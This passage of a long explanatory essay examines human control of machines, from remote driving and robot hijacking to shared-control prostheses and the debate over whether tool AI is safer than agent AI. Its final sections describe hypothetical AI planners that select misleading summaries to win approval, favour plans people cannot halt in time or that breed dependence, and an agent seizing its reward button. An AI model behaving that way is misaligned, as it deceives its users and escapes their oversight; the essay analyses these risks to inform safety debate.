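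Remote driving on real streets also involves problems that have little to do with the network. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. For example, remote drivers braked late for traffic signs or responded impatiently to other road users. Safety-related events were most frequent among people with less than 200 km of remote driving experience. Training should therefore help, but someone has to sit in the car while the remote driver learns.

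### When the connection fails

A remote operator cannot control a machine once the connection is lost, so the designers have to decide beforehand what it will do. A car that keeps following the last command will continue to accelerate if it was already accelerating, while a car whose motor cuts out may roll into a junction. Even a rule like "brake if no command arrives for half a second" is a small policy that the machine has to carry out alone.

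A slow robot in a corridor may only need to stop where it is, but a truck that stops in the middle of a motorway endangers everyone behind it. To pull over, the truck has to recognise lanes, judge the speed of other vehicles and find a safe place to stop, which is already a large part of driving. Interiano says that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no specialist answered its request. Several other companies told Markey that their vehicles would also stop or pull over.

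Markey's office points out that this assumes a vehicle can reach safety without advice. The assumption is weakest when the vehicle has requested help because its software can't interpret its surroundings. The vehicle may be able to stop, but it may not be able to detect whether it has stopped in front of a fire engine.

A delayed command can be as dangerous as a missing one, because an instruction to go may no longer be safe two seconds later. Two safeguards protect people by letting the machine override the operator. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, says its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. Murphy describes a broader safeguard called guarded motion, in which a robot protects itself against the unintended consequences of a person's instructions.

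Murphy warns against relying on remote control as the emergency backup for a machine that normally runs itself, unless the designers have planned a smooth handover. Her example is DarkStar, an unmanned aircraft that crashed. A satellite relay delayed communications by seven seconds, and the pilot's display suited engineers diagnosing a fault better than someone trying to fly. According to Murphy, even experts could not have taken control in time. She still recommends keeping remote control for tasks like retrieving a robot.

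### Cars, robots and surgery

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, though some of the cars will be parked. The assistants work from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. Each takes a request from whichever car needs help and usually spends only seconds on it. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and none would say.

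All seven also assured the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus without hitting anyone. Five other vehicles also passed illegally.

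A car can check whether a suggested path would hit something, but it is much harder for it to check a person's answer to a question its software couldn't resolve. The Waymo had already stopped, which was safe, and the remote assistant's answer made it less safe. The assistant clearly had causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It is unclear from the preliminary account whether the assistant had a poor view of the bus or made a mistake.

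Remote assistants also can't do much about sudden danger. According to a separate NTSB account, another Waymo car braked but still hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says its assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

Tesla gives its operators more direct control. It told Markey that they can drive a car as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while an operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and in May a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing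 its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports two more crashes by October.

The data consist of crash reports, so they would not include successful takeovers. This would explain why, as Lambert notes, every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers, so nobody else can calculate a crash rate. The speeds suggest that delay was not always the main problem, since a car at 2 mph moves only about 22 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. A faster connection also would not have shown the operator a hidden stump.

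Service robots have needed help for similar reasons. Some years ago, *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, an article in Communications of the ACM, described Cognicept, a Singapore company whose 14 operators helped hotel robots that were lost or blocked. Its chief executive estimated that it would take 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator fully occupied. Some problems were not technical. A drunken wedding guest once took a robot to his room, and the operator had to ask the hotel staff to fetch it.

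Home robots can need much more of an operator's time. 1X, which began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, offers to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it has not learned. An operator who steers one robot through a whole chore can't help hundreds of other robots at the same time. The operator also sees inside the home. Bilge Mutlu, a researcher in human-robot interaction, raised this privacy problem in the article about Cognicept, and also the risk that operators would burn out from switching between different types of robot.

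In robotic surgery, one surgeon usually controls one robot from a console in the same room as the patient. The instruments follow the surgeon's hands, and staff beside the patient can step in if the robot fails. Surgeons can also operate from much further away. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and his team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a link with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. Waymo reports a similar delay, 150 milliseconds, for its American assistance centres, but an anaesthetised patient is far more predictable than a street.

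### Hijacked links and recorded operators

A machine that only copies commands has no goal for which it could resist its operator, so it is about as safe as a machine can be from active loss of control. It can still crash, however. Waymo claims that its self-driving cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million miles. The comparison is with ordinary drivers rather than remote ones, but it is a reason to doubt that putting a person at the controls reduces accidents.

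A machine that obeys every command can become dangerous without any harmful goal of its own, because it will also obey an intruder. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington attacked the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery, while people used it to move small blocks. The researchers disrupted the operators' commands, took control of the robot and repeatedly triggered its emergency stop.

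Driverless-vehicle companies protect their links with encryption and checks on the operator's identity. Interiano adds that Aurora's trucks do not allow remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an outsider cannot drive them that way. An intruder who reached the advice channel might still send a false answer, and the school bus incident suggests that a vehicle could act on it. Tesla's operators can do more in an emergency, but so could anyone who broke into their link. The speed limit would restrict the damage if it still worked. Waymo says that an independent audit of its remote assistance covered cybersecurity.

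Remote operation can also produce the data needed to replace the operator. The system can record what the sensors detected and what the person commanded at each moment. Developers can train a neural network to predict the command from the sensor data, which is a form of imitation learning, and then let the network issue commands itself. The machine then has a policy, though its body and original purpose haven't changed. Operators' interventions are especially useful training data because they show what a person did in situations the machine could not handle.

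Motional told Markey that it can use paths its staff have reviewed as training data, with the aim of reducing the need for help. It also said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It attributes the drop to improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Because these figures are shares, whether the total number of requests fell is unclear. Cognicept was also training AI to solve robots' problems before its operators got involved. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, warned in Communications of the ACM that companies that outsource this work lose the chance to learn from it.

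Labour costs give companies a reason to continue in this direction, but companies can still choose whether to record every session. May Mobility says it doesn't keep the raw data it streams to its remote assistants after a session ends. It does log everything they propose.

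## Prostheses and shared control: the machine completes the person's action

Someone with a paralysed arm may be able to operate a robotic one with a joystick, eye movements or a cap that records brain activity. But these signals contain much less information than the arm needs. A joystick moves in two dimensions, while picking up a cup also requires the right height, angle and grip. Brain recordings are so noisy that software often misreads them. Under shared control, the machine supplies what is missing, and the final movement combines the person's command with the machine's own.

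Early shared-control systems helped with a single motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, mention one of the first, a 1963 proposal by Goertz for mechanical arms that handled radioactive material and could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Later systems try to infer the person's goal and help with the whole task. Unlike a machine that only copies commands, such a system needs a policy and a guess about the user's goal, so it can pursue the wrong one.

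### From a nudge to a movement

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into three parts: estimating the person's intent, planning a movement and blending that movement with the person's input.

To estimate intent, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people head for their goals fairly efficiently. The software takes the path so far, adds the best route from there to an object, and compares the total with the best route from the start. If the person has gone far out of their way for that object, they probably want a different one. A cruder method always picks the nearest object. On recordings of eight students steering a robotic arm with their own body movements, the method that used the path identified the right object for significantly more of the time. (The students' target was always the farther of two objects, which put the cruder method at a disadvantage, but Dragan and Srinivasa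 estimate that it would have lost anyway.)

The better method can also fail. When one object stands behind another, the path to the far one also leads to the near one, and a slight wobble makes the software favour the far one. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to crossing a crowded room to speak to someone at the back, when people along the way assume you are coming to see them.

Once the software has chosen a goal, it plans a movement, for example the shortest one that avoids obstacles. It then has to combine this plan with what the person is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many earlier methods were versions of one rule, which they developed further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

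u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_machine

Here u is the command that the arm carries out, u_human is the person's command and u_machine is the command that would move the arm towards the predicted goal. The machine's share, a, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa propose increasing a as the machine becomes more confident in its prediction.

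Suppose there are two cups on a table, one to the left of the hand and one to the right, and the software has no reason to think the person wants one more than the other. The person nudges the joystick left, which is four times as likely if they want the left cup as if they want the right one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. A second nudge to the left makes them 16:1, so the probability that the person wants the left cup is 16/17, or about 94%.

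The software must then turn this probability into a share of control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) measures confidence as the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. With two goals, this equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the more likely goal. If *a* equals that confidence, the machine supplies about 88% of the command after two nudges.

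This helps if the person wants the left cup. But suppose they want the right cup, a tremor caused both nudges, and they now push right. In the table, every command is at full speed, and the software updates the odds before the arm moves.

| Input | Odds, left to right | Machine's share | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1:1 | 0% | Stays still |
| Left (tremor) | 4:1 | 60% | Moves left at full speed |
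| Left (tremor) | 16:1 | 88% | Moves left at full speed |
| Right | 4:1 | 60% | Moves left at a fifth of full speed |
| Right | 1:1 | 0% | Moves right at full speed |
| Right | 1:4 | 60% | Moves right at full speed |

When the person first pushes right, the arm still drifts left, because the machine's share is 60% and the person's is 40%. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the arm follows the machine whenever the machine's share is above one half, which in this example happens when its confidence is above 75%.

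A real arm may receive many inputs a second, so two pushes might take only a fraction of a second. But a tremor would also produce more than two inputs. After five, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, and the person would need five pushes to bring them back to even. The calculation also treats every input as new evidence, although five readings of the same tremor provide little more information than one.

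### When the machine is confident and wrong

The blending rule is simple, but choosing *a* is hard. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) explains that the right share depends on the task, the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and how uncertain the machine's own plan is. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that confidence estimates are noisy, and that users often lose authority over the arm when the machine is very confident.

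One precaution is to limit the machine's share of control. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps that share at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. But if the person pushed at full speed against an equally fast machine, the arm would still move in the machine's direction at 60% of full speed.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a system for robots that normally follow their own policy while a person steps in to correct them. The system gives the person more control when their command points in a different direction from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain or when the person pushes hard. In the cup example, the first push to the right would therefore count for more than under the simple rule. The system also calculates separate shares of control for horizontal movement, height and rotation.

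Opposing commands can also cancel out and leave the arm stuck. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always find an input that frees it, except in contrived cases, such as a machine that always exactly cancels the person's command. The proof doesn't cover an arm that moves freely towards the wrong cup.

In the experiment, eight students grasped objects with two kinds of help from a machine that guessed which object they wanted. Timid help never took full control, while aggressive help took over as soon as the machine's confidence in its guess passed a threshold. In half of the tasks, the researchers made the machine start with the wrong object. Those tasks took 30 seconds longer on average, and timid help worked significantly better in them. On hard tasks where the machine guessed correctly, every student was faster with aggressive help.

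Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help saves time overall if the machine is wrong in less than 16% of cases. If the probabilities in the cup example were accurate, the machine would be wrong 20% of the time after one nudge and 6% after two, so it should wait for the second. However, a study of eight students can't establish a threshold for other arms or users. It also measured only time and preference, so the threshold doesn't account for the greater harm of a wrong guess when the other cup is full of hot coffee.

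The students could usually tell when the arm was going the wrong way and quickly pushed against it. This lowered the machine's confidence, and the arm began to follow them again. Such a correction works only if the person notices the mistake before the arm does any harm.

### Helping before the goal is clear

When the possible goals are equally likely, a machine that follows the simple rule gives no help, even when there is an obvious way to help. Javdani and colleagues treat the person's goal as unknown and choose the movement with the lowest expected penalty across all the possible goals. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so their software calculates as if it will learn the goal at the next step. For each possible movement, it calculates the penalty for then reaching each goal and weights these penalties by the goals' probabilities.

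Suppose both cups are 30 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the system minimises the expected distance still to go. If the hand moves 10 cm straight ahead, it will be 22.4 cm from either cup. If it moves 10 cm towards the left cup, it will be 21.6 cm from that cup and 24.4 cm from the other, an average of 23.0 cm if both are equally likely to be the target. Going straight ahead is therefore better until the person gives a clue. If the left cup is 94% likely to be the target, the weighted average for heading left falls to 21.8 cm, so the hand should turn left. Javdani and colleagues' system also penalises departures from the person's command.

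The software must not treat the arm's own movements as evidence about what the person wants. Otherwise, each step to the left would make the left cup seem more likely, leading to another step left. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by calculating the probabilities from the person's inputs alone. They also assume that people give these inputs without considering the software's help. This was false for some users, who let the arm move mostly on its own and only corrected its course.

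*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) distinguishes blending from "policy shaping" by how the person's and the machine's commands are combined. In blending, the two commands run in parallel and are combined at the end. In policy shaping, which includes Javdani and colleagues' method, the person's command goes into the machine's calculation, and only the machine's command reaches the robot. Policy shaping avoids some of the problems of blending but takes more computing power, and users find it less comfortable.

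### Who moved the arm?

The person chose the cup with two deliberate nudges to the left, and the machine supplied most of the command. It seems fair to say that the person moved the arm, because the machine would have gone right if they had nudged right. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the arm tracked the person's reasons. When the nudges came from a tremor, the arm tracked only a movement of the person's body. The inputs and the arm's first movements were the same in both cases, so no one could tell from a log of them whether the person was in control.

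People's impressions of whether they are in control aren't reliable either. Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study followed the arm's motion after the machine had taken over and didn't realise they were no longer controlling it. The arm was going where they wanted. This is pleasant for the user, but someone who doesn't know the machine has taken over may be slow to notice its mistakes.

Javdani and colleagues found the opposite reaction. They asked ten people with experience in robotics to use two joysticks to make a robot pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, with both blending and the new method. People were faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021), but they felt more in control with blending. The gap between the methods was smaller when people rated whether the robot did what they wanted. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending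 to 7 for the new method, but this preference was not statistically significant. One user got faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

Earlier studies had also disagreed about what users prefer. Kim and colleagues found that people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for tasks like grasping, while You and Hauser found that people preferred full automation for a complex task in simulation. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty explains the difference. People may accept less control when they would otherwise struggle, but see little reason to give it up when they can do the task about as quickly themselves. However, users in Javdani and colleagues' study saved time and still leaned towards blending, so speed cannot be the whole explanation.

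### AI copilots for brain signals

Shared control has the most to offer people whose own signals are too weak to complete a task. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. The four participants were three people without motor impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). Each wore a cap that recorded these signals, and software translated them into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second AI system, the copilot, inferred the participant's goal and helped reach it.

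In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for half a second. According to the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot made the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at acquiring targets and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast.

In the arm task, participants moved four blocks to marked positions on a table. The paralysed man could not do this without the copilot, but with it he took about six and a half minutes and had a success rate of 93%, according to the review. Lee and colleagues' supplementary data include a harder test, moving one block to one target. He succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The other three participants succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts with it and 25 of 80 without it. The single-block test ended when the participant put the block down anywhere, whereas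 in the four-block task participants could pick up a misplaced block and try again. This may explain much of the gap between the paralysed man's success rates in the two tasks.

The copilot could easily predict what a person wanted to do. Its camera system searched for small cubes and crosses, so the possible objects and destinations were defined in advance. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, and the copilot automatically picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or target. Participants steered the arm across the table, while the machine controlled its height and grip. Prediction would be harder in a kitchen, where there are many more objects and people do many more things with them.

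Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, says that the AI helps without taking control away from the user. This is largely true for someone who couldn't otherwise complete the task, but a participant who drifted over the wrong block had no way to tell the arm to leave it alone. In some of the paralysed man's trials, the researchers used a stricter rule that also considered the direction of movement. The arm still picked up the wrong block once and twice failed to put a block down on a target it had reached.

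Fernández also points out that the study included only one patient, had no control group and did not use tasks from daily life. Lee and colleagues tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day but stopped because the software couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough. The results therefore come from people whose brain signals the system could already read.

The person's signal can also start an action instead of steering it. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied men wore a motorised frame on one arm and used brain signals or eye movements to start each stage of drinking from a cup. The frame then reached, grasped or lifted by itself. Participants took an average of 2.1 seconds to start a stage, and the researchers reported no unwanted side effects. The person chooses when the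 frame acts but leaves the movement itself to the machine, much as a user does with a coding agent that waits for approval before each command.

### Extending thought instead of movement

A brain signal can also influence a computer's reasoning, not just the movement of a limb. *BCI Control of Heuristic Search Algorithms* connected a brain-computer interface to software that solves puzzles by searching through possible moves, and the person's mental state changed how the software searched. This was only a proof of concept on two standard problems, and most participants were unfamiliar with that kind of problem-solving.

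The ambition behind shared control goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In it, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He distinguished this partnership from artificial intelligence and from the "mechanically extended man", whose machines only extend his abilities. People would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

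The engineer Douglas Engelbart broadened the idea in a 1962 report, which appeared in a 1963 book as *Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*. He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system, so a better computer would help only if people also learned to work differently. This approach, which researchers now call intelligence augmentation, leaves the choice of goals to the person, as an artificial arm should.

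Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla and researcher at OpenAI, applied a similar idea to language models in a talk in June 2025. He compared good AI products to the armoured suit of the comic-book hero Iron Man. *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises his advice as building suits that make people more capable rather than robots that replace them. The suit is a tool that gives its wearer strength, sensors and information, but it can also act without a prompt, according to Wang's notes on the talk, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025).

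Karpathy therefore recommended an "autonomy slider" that lets users choose how much to delegate. In the code editor Cursor, a user can accept a short completion, ask for a change to a selected passage or a larger one, or let an agent work across the whole project. The slider divides a task between person and software roughly as shared control divides a movement, except that the person sets the division. A robotic arm's software may change its share several times while the person reaches for a cup, whereas a programmer knows which mode they have chosen.

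The slider also has no equivalent of blending. Software can average two velocities into a sensible movement, but it can't average two sentences or two plans. When a programmer describes a function and the model writes it, the description is only an input and all the code comes from the model, as in policy shaping. The programmer has to regain control afterwards by checking the result. Karpathy wanted this cycle of generating and checking to be as fast as possible, with the AI on a tight leash.

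His case for partial autonomy depended on reliability. He recalled a 2014 ride in a Waymo prototype that needed no intervention, and said that much work still remained to make it a dependable product. Unreliability is a good reason for a person to keep checking a system, but that reason weakens as the system improves. The person may still have other reasons to stay involved, such as wanting to decide what the work is for.

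### Where the comparison with a limb fails

The user of an assistive arm already has a goal, so the arm can be wrong about it. Javdani and colleagues assume in their model that the person has one of a fixed set of goals, and in their experiment they told people which object to pick up. If an arm brings tea to someone who was reaching for coffee, it has made a mistake that the person can see.

People often go to a language model before they know what they want. Suppose an employee asks for help with a resignation letter. The model suggests asking for a different manager instead, explains why, and drafts the request. The employee is convinced and sends it. They may have discovered what they wanted all along, or the model may have talked them into it, and there may be no earlier goal that would show which.

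This also makes a mistake harder to correct. Dragan and Srinivasa's students pushed back because they could compare the arm's direction with a target they already had in mind, but the employee has to judge the suggestion partly by the reasons that came with it. The employee is better off for having asked if those reasons are good, but if they are subtly bad, the employee may feel as little resistance as the students who followed the arm without noticing that it had taken over.

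The model's developers also can't easily use Javdani and colleagues' remedy, which was to ignore the arm's own movements when estimating the person's goal. The employee's next message is a reply to the model's last one, so what looks like new evidence of the employee's wishes may partly reflect the model's suggestion. Experiments with cups and blocks can't measure how strong this effect is, because the person's goal stays the same throughout.

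Whether a model augments a person therefore depends on how that person uses it. An editor who knows what an article should argue can ask it for better sentences and reject any that change the meaning. Someone who asks it what to argue, and why, has handed over part of what Licklider expected people to keep. The same difficulty applies to cyborgism, a proposal for researchers to think in close partnership with language models while supplying the goals themselves.

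## The argument that an AI without its own goals is safer

Supporters of cyborgism and of tool AI make broadly the same argument. They expect a system that has no goals of its own, and leaves every choice of action to a person, to be less likely to escape human control. The argument needs four premises:

1. An AI system escapes human control only if it selects actions towards some end over many steps.
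2. In tool and augmentation designs, a person makes those selections.
3. The person can recognise a harmful proposal.
4. The design stays as its developers built it.

A tool that met all four conditions could still give bad answers, but nothing would happen until a person acted on them. Whether people recognise harmful proposals depends on how reviewers behave, and whether the design stays unchanged depends largely on competition. People have been arguing since at least 2012 about the first two premises, which concern what a tool is and what could go wrong with one.

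### Losing control without an agent

Programs can get out of control without choosing anything. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and severely slowed thousands of computers. He had no way to recall it. But the program followed fixed rules, so administrators could block it once they worked out what it did, and they largely succeeded within days. A program that chose each step to keep itself running could have responded to their countermeasures. The first premise is therefore slightly too strong, but it holds reasonably well for the active form of loss of control, in which a system undermines the people trying to stop it.

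It is false for the passive form, which requires no agent at all, only people who stop checking.

*Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes how far a system has goals, meaning a set of preferences it acts on, from how much say people have in what it does. A system with few preferences usually needs a lot of human direction. But the guide describes a hypothetical exception, an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging books about them. It runs on its own without trying to bring about any particular result. Conversely, a closely supervised system may have strong preferences that its supervisors merely hold in check. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has few preferences and a lot of supervision, and either could change without the other.

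According to the guide's summary, Bostrom sorts advanced systems into oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next; sovereigns, which pursue aims on their own, possibly over the long term; and tools. He doubts these types differ much in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. For instance, an oracle could supply the design for a sovereign. He also thinks it is less obvious than it seems which types are safer. A system that obeys one person is only as safe as that person, and people can misuse an oracle that works as intended.

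### Karnofsky's case for tools

When Karnofsky made his objection, the usual proposal for a safe question-answerer was an oracle confined to a "box". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines the dangers of an oracle that might be unfriendly and whether confinement would help. Karnofsky thought his tool needed no box. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he points out that neither of a tool's two steps, calculating and reporting, is an instruction to maximise anything. He calls it a category error to say such a program wants something, and sees no reason for its reports to be deceptive.

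Karnofsky used ordinary software as evidence. Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show Jeopardy!, could answer aloud as a contestant, but it could just as easily display its best candidate answers with a score for each. He expected more powerful systems to have the same two modes, as long as their programmers could separate scoring actions from carrying them out. It seemed to him that intelligence always involves these separate steps, but he was less sure of this.

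One of three replies he had already heard was that general AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, resulting in a better tool.

Others said that a tool would need to collect data, which is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend what else to collect, and why. People could later let it skip some reviews of its recommendations, once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended. This is sensible engineering, but it is also how a tool becomes an agent. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), recognised the pattern from his own work. He writes a script to answer a question, and once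 it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

The remaining reply was that somebody would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore any theory of safe agents that researchers had produced, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### A planner that only prints its plans

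Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that "tool" describes a system's outward behavior, while the danger depends on the calculation inside it. An agent and a planning tool would both need a model of the world, some understanding of what the user wants and a way to search for plans. Most of the difficult safety problems come with those parts.

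No planner can examine every possible plan, even for a road trip. Weighted A*, a search method Yudkowsky mentions, saves time by concentrating on promising routes and guarantees only that its answer is within a known factor of the best one. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 20 minutes, the method may return any route of up to 30 minutes, depending on the details of the algorithm. This hardly matters to a driver, but someone who asks for a plan to cure a disease will similarly get one that was easy for the search to construct, and it may have other effects that nobody thought to rule out.

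Planning better than people do may also take more than a quick search. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to do original mathematics and write new software. A planner that could make such discoveries would also have to do research and write programs, so its "calculation" would consist of many steps, each chosen because it helped to reach an answer. No person would choose those steps. The second premise would still be true of actions in the outside world, but only if the research stayed inside the computer.

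Karnofsky's tool also has to explain its plan, and an honest explanation may be useless. If someone had asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why they should move a pawn, the full answer would have been a tree of billions of possible moves. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

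The obvious remedy, preferring plans that people understand, makes people's reactions part of the score. Yudkowsky repeats an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system only answered a question, but it chose the answer for its effect on the patient.

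### Two ways to score a plan

Whether a planner would work against its users depends on what it predicts when it scores a plan. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that his tool's prediction step is ambiguous. The program could predict what would happen if people carried out the plan, or what would happen if the program displayed the plan.

Suppose a city council asks for a plan to reduce traffic delays. The planner has two ideas, bus lanes and a charge for driving in the centre. The bus lanes would remove a lot of parking, and the planner can either mention this in the summary or leave it out.

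| What the planner displays | Fall in delays if the council adopts it | Chance that the council adopts it | Expected fall from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes, with a full summary | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Road charge, with a full summary | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Bus lanes, with no mention of parking | 30% | 80% | 24% |

A planner that scores each plan as if the council had adopted it ranks the bus lanes first, and this scoring doesn't favor the misleading summary over the full one. But if the planner scores the effect of displaying each plan, it selects the misleading summary, even though nobody told it to deceive the council and it only prints text.

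The first kind of planner fits Karnofsky's definition, since it reports which action would do best and does not try to get anyone to take it. So the objection that a planner is a hidden optimiser is correct for some designs but not others. However, developers have to know which kind they have built, and the first kind is harder to specify than it sounds, because the planner still needs a rule for writing summaries. If the rule is to write whatever people will later agree was a good summary, the planner's score again depends on their reactions.

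Armstrong adds two consequences of letting a planner predict people's reactions. If people would hate a plan halfway through, an agent could still carry it out, but a tool's users would stop. A planner that predicts this will give such plans a low score and favour ones that people never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. It will also favour plans that bring people back for more advice, since its help would improve the results. People could then grow dependent on the system even though it has no preference that they do so. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

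A reader of his essay pointed out that the same foresight could also help. A monstrous plan achieves nothing if people refuse it, so a planner that anticipates their refusal has a reason to look for a more acceptable one. This helps with obviously monstrous plans but does little about those whose summaries make them look acceptable.

### Can an interface make the plan readable?

Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI would kill its users and seize its own reward button. Karnofsky suggested taking AIXI's formula for the best policy and printing the policy instead of running it. A fixed program that maximises nothing would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the formula until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy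 by other means, and automate more of the process only after repeated success.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI couldn't represent what Karnofsky wanted. Its formula ranks streams of sensory input, so its goal can be a signal that reports a cured patient but not the cure itself. It may also model the world in terms people wouldn't recognise. A program that describes a plan's effects must also select which of countless effects to report. Suppose two plans would both rescue someone's grandmother from a fire, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information that people value music may describe the two plans identically.

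Karnofsky granted that the difficulties were real but thought that programmers routinely overcame them. He gave the example of Google Maps, whose raw calculations nobody could follow but whose map shows clearly what it recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for finding out. The two did not reach agreement.

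Today's language models are more like the Netflix entry than the map, because nobody can read the reasons for a recommendation directly from the calculation. Unlike either example, they can explain a recommendation in fluent English. But the same system produces the explanation, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Neither critic claimed that tools have no advantage. A comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that an AI meant as a tool would go wrong in much the same way as one meant as an agent, but it doesn't completely deny a difference in safety. *Superintelligence 15*, the guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that a preview of a plan is most useful when the system suspects that something might matter to people but isn't sure. If the system fully understands what people value, they don't need the preview, and if it doesn't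 know that a certain feature would horrify them, it won't point it out.

### What happened to the prediction

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) compares both sides' expectations with real systems and judges both fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for far more things than supporters of tool AI would have predicted, but they were still "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the paper's author. This evidence fits fairly well with Karnofsky's narrower claim that general AI need not be an agent.

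The description is now out of date. Developers have since connected language models to browsers, terminals and payment systems, and the resulting agents can work for long periods without help. Each side was partly right. The same model can serve as a tool or as an agent, as Karnofsky expected, and turning a tool into an agent is easy, as his critics warned.

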